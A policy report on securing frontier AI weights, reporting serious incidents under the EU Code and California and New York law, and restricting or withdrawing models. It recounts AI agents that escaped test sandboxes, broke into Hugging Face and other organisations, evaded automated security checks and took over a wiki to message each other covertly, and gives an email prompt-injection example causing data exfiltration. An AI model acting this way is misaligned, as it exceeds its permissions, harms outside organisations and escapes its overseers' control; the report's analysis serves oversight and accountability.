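RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It didn't think a company could use off-the-shelf tools and standard methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of its experts doubted that any system could significantly hinder such an attacker, while others thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone.

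A developer's record of no known thefts doesn't prove that its models haven't been stolen. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. RAND also found that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years.

Security can be worthwhile even if it would eventually fail against the strongest attacker. It stops criminals and most insiders, and it can delay a theft until the model is less valuable. Extra layers also help against an attacker who keeps trying. If each layer stops 80% of attempts, two independent layers let 4% through, so an attacker who tries 50 times has an 87% chance of getting in at least once. With four layers, the chance falls to about 8%. In practice, though, layers are rarely fully independent, and one administrator with the passwords to all four could undo most of the benefit.

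The main drawback of higher security levels is slower work. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than lower levels do, and at SL5 engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff which restrictions they could work under, since researchers may quit or find ways around the rules if the rules make their jobs impossible.

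Anthropic has begun to measure how much isolation would slow its work. According to its *Previous goals*, the company planned early in 2026 to simulate its main work on isolated networks at a very small scale. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months to concentrate on ordinary security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test the slowdown, though it had given physical security less attention. It now plans to run some models for use in isolated environments soon.

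The timing of Anthropic's ordinary security improvements is more worrying, because its models could become far more worth stealing before the work is done. The company considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its target date for hardening its internal systems is 1 July 2027, when it aims to have completed only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements, though it hopes to finish on time or early.

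The main argument for government involvement is that a company that accepted these costs alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States. A later RAND report considers government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, security approval for companies that sell to federal agencies, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with more government help. Federal approval would give companies a commercial reason to improve their security, but it would have little influence on a developer that didn't want government contracts.

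Until such a scheme exists, signatories of the Code have to include the risk of theft when they decide whether a model's overall risk is acceptable. If a developer believes that a state could steal a model and that the consequences would be unacceptable, it can't justify keeping the model on the grounds that nobody else could protect it either. Developers can also limit what could be stolen by deleting research versions that lack safeguards as soon as they no longer need them.

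## Reporting serious incidents

A developer whose safeguards or security fail may have only a few days to tell the authorities. The first sign can be a security alert, an email from a hospital or a newspaper story that mentions a chatbot. The developer then has to work out whether a serious incident has happened, whether its model contributed, and whom to tell.

### From the first signal to a decision

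Under Commitment 9 of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must look for incidents themselves by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, customers and companies that have modified the model how to report incidents to the developer or directly to the authorities.

The person who receives a signal should note the time, save the relevant logs without waiting for a decision on whether the event is reportable, and pass the case to a named duty officer. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, a conversation from six weeks ago will already be gone when someone complains about it. If a customer has zero data retention, the developer has to ask for the customer's own records.

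### Which events the laws cover

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code sets deadlines for reporting all four harms and adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, and a breach that causes none of the four harms isn't clearly a serious incident under the Act. A signatory should still report such a breach, because the separate deadline would have little purpose if it applied only to breaches that caused one of those harms.

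The American definition is narrower. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
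4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind requires no actual harm. New York's RAISE Act covers the same four, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it to the AI Office within five days but wouldn't have to report it to either state. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that also covers thefts of weights that damage property, but that definition doesn't apply to incident reports.

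| | The Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |

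The 15-day and 24-hour limits in the table match the text of SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the final amendments kept New York's 72-hour limit. California's civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers.

A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model has a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidelines on that duty, but the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that they don't address the model developer's duty under Article 55. If a loan-screening tool seriously infringed applicants' rights in 2028, the software firm selling it and the model's developer might each have to report to a different authority, with detailed guidance only for the software firm.

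### What the Code requires at each stage

A signatory's first deadline depends on the harm:

- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach
- **Ten days** for a death
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law

The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define. If an incident falls into more than one group, the developer should meet the shortest deadline.

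Suppose a logistics firm uses an AI agent to handle its email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent responds by sending out the firm's customer records. The table shows what the model's developer might report.

| Information the Code requires | In the example | First due |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 28 August to 1 September | Initial report |
| 2. The harm and who suffered it | Criminals obtained the records of 40,000 customers | Initial report |
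| 3. The chain of events | The agent read the message and sent out the files | Initial report |
| 4. The model involved | The exact snapshot behind the agent | Initial report |
| 5. Material that shows the model's involvement | The firm's email logs and the developer's record of requests | Initial report |
| 6. The developer's response | It blocked similar messages and warned the firm | Initial report |
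| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Alert other companies that use email agents | Initial report |
| 8. A root cause analysis, with the model's inputs and outputs | Why the filter missed the hidden instructions | Final report, or an update if ready |
| 9. Related patterns, including near misses | Three similar attempts in August that failed | Final report, or an update if ready |

Developers report all this to the best of their knowledge and record what they don't yet know. An incomplete report on day five therefore complies with the Code, but waiting until day twelve to file a complete one normally doesn't. The European Commission issued a template with fields for this information on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

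California requires much less. Its form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

Suppose the developer learned of the email agent's breach on 1 September 2027.

| Date | What is due | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | Nothing yet | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
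| 6 September | Initial report | Five days after awareness |
| 4 October | First update | Four weeks after the initial report, if filed on 6 September |
| 20 October | Nothing yet | The developer resolves the incident |
| 19 December | Final report | 60 days after resolution |
| 19 December 2032 | End of the minimum retention period for a final report written on 19 December 2027 | Five years after the document's date |

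The five days include a weekend because the Code counts these deadlines in days and uses "business days" only elsewhere. If the developer files early, on 3 September, the first update is due on 1 October. Further updates are then due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

An incident is resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. A case can therefore close even if stolen records are never recovered. The developer decides when it has done enough, so a reviewer should ask what changed on the day the case closed.

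Developers must keep all relevant information gathered under Commitment 9 for five years from the date of each document or of the incident, whichever is later. A developer that deletes the whole file five years after the breach would therefore delete the final report several months too early.

Neither state would require a report on this breach as described, since nobody was hurt. If it did meet the states' definitions, New York's deadline would be 4 September and California's 16 September.

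### When a company is "aware"

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory must also report if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof. European data-protection authorities apply a somewhat more forgiving standard to personal data breaches, treating a company as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty.

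California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the RAISE Act, New York's 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a company had good grounds for suspicion on the first day but investigated for three weeks before deciding that an incident had occurred, it might meet New York's deadline but miss the Code's five-day deadline by more than two weeks.

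None of these tests specifies whose knowledge counts. A night-shift engineer may see an alert that never reaches the legal department. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company could postpone its deadline by not telling them. A sounder rule is to start the reporting period when anyone responsible for handling such alerts has enough information to suspect an incident. The company should record that time even if it later decides there was nothing to report.

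### How indirect a cause can be

Suppose a model misreads a drug chart, a doctor relies on its answer and the patient dies. The developer should report the death because the model contributed to it indirectly, even though the doctor made the final decision. If a man dies by suicide after using a chatbot only to plan holidays, the developer does not need to report his death.

Many cases will fall between these two. A user may have discussed despair with a chatbot for months before his death, and the chatbot may have urged him to get help every time except one. The developer can't know whether that one answer mattered. But if the answer could plausibly have made his death more likely, the developer has grounds for reasonable suspicion and should file a report that explains the doubt.

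The state laws cover fewer harms that a model caused only remotely. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one in which the model would "materially contribute" to harm on a very large scale, so a single suicide wouldn't qualify as one.

Even under the Code's broad wording, a developer can report an incident only if it can learn that its model played a part. If a programmer copies a faulty line of code from a model and that line shuts down a water plant two years later, the plant's engineers may find the fault without learning where the line came from.

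### Whether near misses count

Under the Code, near-miss data belong in the report on a related serious incident, and developers don't have to report each near miss separately. A developer may also have to update its Model Report if a near miss undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. California and New York cover harmless events only if they involve the kind of deception described above.

New York's original bill went further. Mondaq describes a version that covered events suggesting a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorised access to its weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Developers would have had to report such an event within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The legislature replaced this definition of an incident with California's.

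Whether an event counts as a near miss or an incident also depends on who classifies it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that distinguishes incidents from hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats the July break-in at Hugging Face as an incident because it compromised the company's infrastructure. California officials decided that the same event didn't require a report.

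Developers should keep a register of near misses and record for each one the same nine items that the Code requires for serious incidents. They will need much of that information if a similar failure later causes harm.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, several AI models escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The incident mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling, also took part.

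OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw models using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call let the tests continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an internal service failed. It made repairs and resumed testing, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the other team's observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these as missed chances to act.

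The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The Next Web reported that they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to the agents on 20 July, after a security alert the day before. It told Hugging Face on 21 July and published its first account the same day.

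Other organisations were affected too. In its updates to that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners on 28 July. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Its disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another case affected a security company.

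The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no access. On 27 July it notified Irregular and sent notices to all three organisations, but reached only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First intrusion into an affected organisation | 11 July | April |
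| Developer identified it | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer notified the affected organisation | 21 July | 27 July |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

If the Code's five-day rule applied, OpenAI's initial report to the AI Office was due by 25 July and Anthropic's by 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its account. If the five days ran from the first suspicious finding, each deadline would be a day earlier. OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to tell the victim once it knew, but Hugging Face had already spent several days dealing with an attacker that OpenAI could have identified from its own records.

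Similar cases emerged later. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

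In another case, from the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

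### What is known of the reports to regulators

The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki, but it wouldn't disclose the date. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. The Next Web noted that nobody has shown any measurable harm from the takeover, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any.

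No similar confirmation has emerged for the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's three incidents, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act required reports. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents.

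The Alliance has the better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol's role, but that argument is harder to extend to the research model. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant to test the model outside its own systems. Signatories of the Code also promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which begins before release, though a voluntary code can't expand the legal duty. For Anthropic, much depends on whether the two named models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were already on the market when each test was run.

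Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Formal cases could follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

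An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. That is true for the first three kinds of incident, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and no one has reported damage near $1 billion.

Whether the fourth kind applies is more debatable. The Next Web reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. It could argue that evading a security check isn't the same as deceiving the agents' developer, or that the behaviour didn't materially increase a risk of catastrophe. Officials therefore need to issue guidance on what "deceptive" means before the next such case.

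Developers file California reports confidentially through a channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state must produce anonymised summaries each year from 1 January 2027, so the public doesn't yet know even how many reports have been filed. New York's reporting duty hasn't begun, and the state's annual reports start in 2028.

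According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, citing its own incident as the reason.

### Too many reports or too few

The first worry about wider reporting is that it would produce too many reports to read. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If 30,000 of them reached the AI Office and each took two hours to read, that would be 60,000 hours, or a year's work for about 35 people. That is about a third of the 100 staff the Code's chairs asked for in the Office's entire AI safety unit.

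Data protection offers some evidence that companies do over-report. After the EU's privacy law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches in 2018, Britain's regulator soon received about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need to be reported. These calls wasted time, but a short conversation settled many of the doubtful cases. The Code also reduces the burden by letting signatories add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they happen within the first incident's reporting period.

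The second worry is that a report will become evidence against the company that wrote it. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, compares this to data-breach notices, which don't automatically lead to penalties, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but doesn't bar their use in lawsuits, and officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to prefer a short report with few opinions, which is the least useful kind for preventing a repeat.

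When companies keep near misses to themselves, others can run into the same danger, as happened in aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

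The US government responded with a confidential reporting system for near misses. NASA has run it since 1976, instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. The system has collected more than a million reports, but they can't show how many crashes it prevented, because flying became safer over the same period for many other reasons.

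Better measurements exist for data breaches. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states before and after they required companies to notify people whose data had leaked. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. This modest reduction came from telling the people at risk, which a confidential report to a regulator doesn't do.

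In the summer, Anthropic found its three intrusions within three days of OpenAI's public disclosure, after at least one had gone unnoticed since April. A confidential report to Brussels or Sacramento would have led to that discovery only if an official had quickly passed on a warning, and California's yearly summary would have come far too late. Hugging Face also published a 23-page account of the attack, and Fortune (2026) described strong pressure on OpenAI to share its own lessons. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants companies to be required to publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did. Other developers could learn a great deal from such records, but attackers could too, so a developer would have to withhold some details until everyone affected had fixed the flaw.

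Regulators could adapt the aviation model by separating serious incidents from near misses. Developers would still report serious incidents, within the current deadlines, to an authority that can punish them. Every three months, they would report near misses, grouped by type, to a body that can't impose fines and removes the companies' names. If a near miss revealed a weakness that other developers probably shared, that body would warn them within two or three days. The late-May warning at OpenAI would have been worth sharing this way, because other companies were running similar tests. A misconfigured test had already let a Claude model into an outside organisation's systems in April, and Anthropic hadn't noticed.

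## Restricting, withdrawing and retiring a model

After reporting an incident, the developer also has to correct the model to prevent another one. Its options range from a stricter filter to erasing the weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out an early and detailed plan for preparing these options in advance. Much of its list of corrections was adapted from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and colleagues.

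### From a stricter filter to deletion

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the corrections into five groups: limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities or features, and permitted uses, plus shutdown. The table lists the main options roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Correction | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter filter | Block requests for working malware | The filter also refuses some legitimate requests |
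| Removed tool | Turn off web browsing | Products that need the tool stop working |
| Limits on users | Cap requests per hour, or serve only vetted customers | Innocent users lose access |
| Return to an earlier version | Point the product name back to last month's snapshot | The old version may have flaws that the new one fixed |
| Suspension | Switch the model off until staff find the cause | Every customer loses the service |
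| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model for good | Customers have to rebuild their products |
| Deletion | Erase every copy of the weights | Nobody can study or restore the model |

The order isn't strict, since banning one account affects fewer people than a new filter does. The choice of measure should depend on the harm. A cap on requests slows someone generating thousands of fake posts but does little to stop someone who needs one answer about a pathogen.

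Developers can also combine corrections. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and people use the model to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services, then spends several months tracing the attackers before it raises the limit again.

### Preparing before anything goes wrong

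The paper borrows its procedure from cybersecurity:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for acting, assigns roles and agrees on backup arrangements with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** It watches for those thresholds and separates real incidents from false alarms.
3. **Execution.** It tells the authorities, contains the harm and then repairs the underlying fault.
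4. **Recovery and follow-up.** It tests the repair, decides whether to restore the service, compensates customers where appropriate and examines why it missed the problem.

Containing an incident is separate from repairing the weakness that allowed it. If a user is designing a pathogen with the model, closing the account contains the incident, but another user can do the same until the developer changes the model or its filters.

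The hardest part of preparation is deciding who may shut the model down. In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. The security team works out what is happening by five, while the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader can shut the model down without asking anyone, but only because the company's written plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. Sharing the power this widely makes a needless shutdown more likely, but a developer can reverse one within hours.

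Much of the 2023 proposal has since become a duty under the Code, as the European Commission's text shows, but the parts that would protect customers have not.

| Proposal in 2023 | Position now |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for acting | Duty under the Code: the Model Report lists conditions that would overturn the decision to release |
| Monitor the released model | Duty under the Code |
| Assign responsibility for responding | Duty under the Code, which covers the response to serious incidents |
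| Find the root cause | Duty under the Code after a serious incident |
| Share lessons with competitors | Voluntary, through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement |
| Get independent approval before restoring a withdrawn model | The Code requires a new assessment, but no outsider has to approve the return |
| Arrange backups and refunds for customers | Left to contracts |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the Forum's members put their agreement into practice. China requires incident reports and pre-release assessments, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues judge its emergency preparation underdeveloped in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They propose that Chinese developers commit to safety policies in advance.

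### When the Code requires restriction, withdrawal or recall

Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable or soon will be, but only "as necessary", so the signatory may make a mild correction if that is enough.

The Code doesn't define withdrawal or recall, but the AI Act defines both for AI systems, and its definitions carry over naturally to models. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall means getting the product back from people who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Switching off a model that runs only on the developer's computers does both. The difference matters when a customer has a copy on its own machines, because ending sales would leave that copy running.

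The developer of the imaginary model from earlier sections accepted the cyber risk on condition that the model's filter stopped at least 95% of attack requests in a monthly test. If the result falls to 80%, four times as many attack requests get through as at 95%. The developer could limit hacking-related requests to vetted customers the same day, retrain the filter and assess the risk again. If the new filter stops 97%, the developer can reopen access. If it stops only 85%, the restriction has to stay. If attackers are also getting around the restriction, the developer has to withdraw the model.

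Measure 4.2 commits signatories to making the risk acceptable "prior to proceeding". On the plainest reading, a developer can't keep selling the model on the old terms while it looks for a fix. But the measure sets no deadline for the first restriction, so a developer should write one into its safety framework. The measure also covers development and internal use, so withdrawing a model from customers doesn't entitle staff to keep using it.

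Neither California's nor New York's law requires a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, though both can hold a large developer to a promise in its published framework. Most of the frameworks METR examined give conditions for halting a launch, but a promise to halt a launch is easier to keep than a promise to withdraw a product people already pay for. In the EU, the Commission can also order a recall.

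### How fast three corrections were

On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users. The company later said that some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but that it went ahead because its other test results were good. By Sunday it had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

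The second case involved xAI's chatbot Grok. On 29 December 2025 the social network X introduced a feature that let users edit posted images with Grok in one click. Many used it to undress women in photographs, and some to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Elon Musk was publicly warning users about illegal images by 3 January. The company limited the feature to paying customers on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that it was blocking all users from undressing real people.

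In the third case, OpenAI stopped work on models it hadn't released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

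| | GPT-4o | Grok | OpenAI's research models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From release to recognising the problem | 2 days | 5 days at most | Not a release; start of the access unclear |
| From release to first correction | 2 days | 11 days | Pause began on 20 September |
| From release to fuller correction | 4 days | 16 days | Pause lasted 11 days |
| What came back | The previous version | Image editing with a block on undressing real people | Training without live internet access |

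xAI's delay had little to do with detection, since Musk knew of the problem at least six days before the first restriction. The editing feature was also separate from the rest of Grok, so the company could have switched it off without shutting down the chatbot. Its first correction changed who could make the images but left paying customers able to make them.

OpenAI's September pause was its second in two months. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after the first pause. During the second, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". No outsider could check that condition, because it depended on the company's own confidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, proposed a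 firmer rule that would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month. Beaumont reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" when OpenAI weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. No customer had yet built on the model, so the delay did not disrupt any products.

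### What a 35-second stop can do

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system checks a research job's permission each time the job requests output from a model, and after a stop order the next check fails. Stored permissions cause the delay, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), and OpenAI aims to eliminate it. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, all the checks fail and the models stop.

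The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or an automated monitor, decides to stop the job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, after which staff were expected to pause the activity. Those 30 minutes are about fifty times as long as the 35-second final step, and staff need more time to decide. According to Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

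凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's monitors can now pause a job without waiting for a person when the risk is high enough. This suits research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. It is harder to justify for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's customer services, which the company says have their own means of taking a model down. A reviewer should therefore ask every developer how long it takes to go from the first alert to the stop, separately for research and for products.

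### Customers and users who depend on a model

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. Neither had been available long enough for many people to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models once other businesses had built products on them.

Contracts add to the pressure to keep a model running. A 99.9% uptime guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The paper recommends an exception for safety shutdowns, so that a developer doesn't owe damages for acting quickly or feel pushed to restore a dangerous model. In return, customers can reasonably ask for terms such as credits for lost service and a definition of "safety" that excludes ordinary cost-cutting.

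Notice periods work for planned retirements but not for emergencies. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which gives a software firm time to test a replacement. A developer that has just learned its model helps people make weapons can't wait 60 days. It can still contact hospitals before hobbyists, provided it has kept a list of customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous.

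Those customers need a tested backup, which might be an older model, simpler software or human staff. The developer could also keep the current model running for a short list of them, but in one of the paper's scenarios the company rejects this option because attackers could break into the approved accounts. If a new model turns out to deceive its developer, its predecessor may do the same, so the developer should check the older model before switching customers to it.

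Some users become attached to a model, and a stored backup does not make up for losing access to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users said they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which at ChatGPT's size is hundreds of thousands of people.

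OpenAI had earlier corrected GPT-4o for flattery. The model's warmth made it risky for some users and also harder to withdraw, so if a developer delays correcting such a model, more users will be attached to it later. When a developer plans to retire a model, it can limit users' distress by giving longer notice, letting them export their conversations and referring those who seem to be in crisis to support.

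Measure 4.2 contains no exception for models that people depend on. But withdrawing a model can itself injure people, for example if a crisis service loses the software that sorts its calls. The best way to comply without causing such harm is to restrict a model early, while adding a filter or removing a tool is still enough.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

These measures don't work once people have downloaded the weights. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. Anyone with a copy on their own computer can run it without the developer's permission and make more copies.

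Taking down a model's original download doesn't remove existing copies. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model. Other users soon re-uploaded the same weights there, and anyone who had already downloaded them could keep using them.

A developer that discovers a serious danger in its open-weight model can still do several useful things:

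- It can end its own downloads and ask hosting sites and cloud companies to remove the model, which makes the weights harder for newcomers to find.
- It can publish a corrected version and explain why users should switch. Responsible businesses may do so, but attackers won't.
- It can warn the people who can block the harm elsewhere, such as the makers of vulnerable software or companies that sell synthetic DNA.
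- It can hold back the weights of its next model until it has dealt with the same danger.

A published model can also force another developer to correct its closed model. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers use leaked weights to find prompts that defeat the filters of a stronger, closed model. Its developer can't fix the filters fast enough and has to take the model off the market. Developers should therefore retest their filters whenever a much more capable open-weight model appears.

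### What remains after retirement

Most models leave the market because a better one replaces them. Some of the developer's duties end when a model is withdrawn, while others continue for years.

| Duty under the Code | After the model leaves the market |
|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring | Ends |
| Six-monthly updates to the Model Report | End |
| Keeping the risks of internal use acceptable | Continues if staff still use the model |
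| Reporting serious incidents | Continues through the rest of the model's lifecycle |
| Securing the weights | Continues until the developer deletes or publishes them |
| Keeping technical records | Continues until at least 10 years after release |
| Keeping incident records | Continues for at least five years after the incident or the document's date, whichever is later |

The technical records cover the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. The ten-year retention period starts on the day the model goes on the market. A developer that releases a model on 7 June 2027 and retires it in 2029 must keep these records until at least 7 June 2037.

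The retention period for evaluations can end before the one for incident files. If a customer's old copy contributes to a death in 2036, the developer must keep the incident file until at least 2041, but in 2037 it could discard the evaluations that would help explain the death. Signatories to the Code must also keep track of their key decisions on risk, but the Code doesn't specify for how long. A careful developer would keep all these records until the last of the periods ends.

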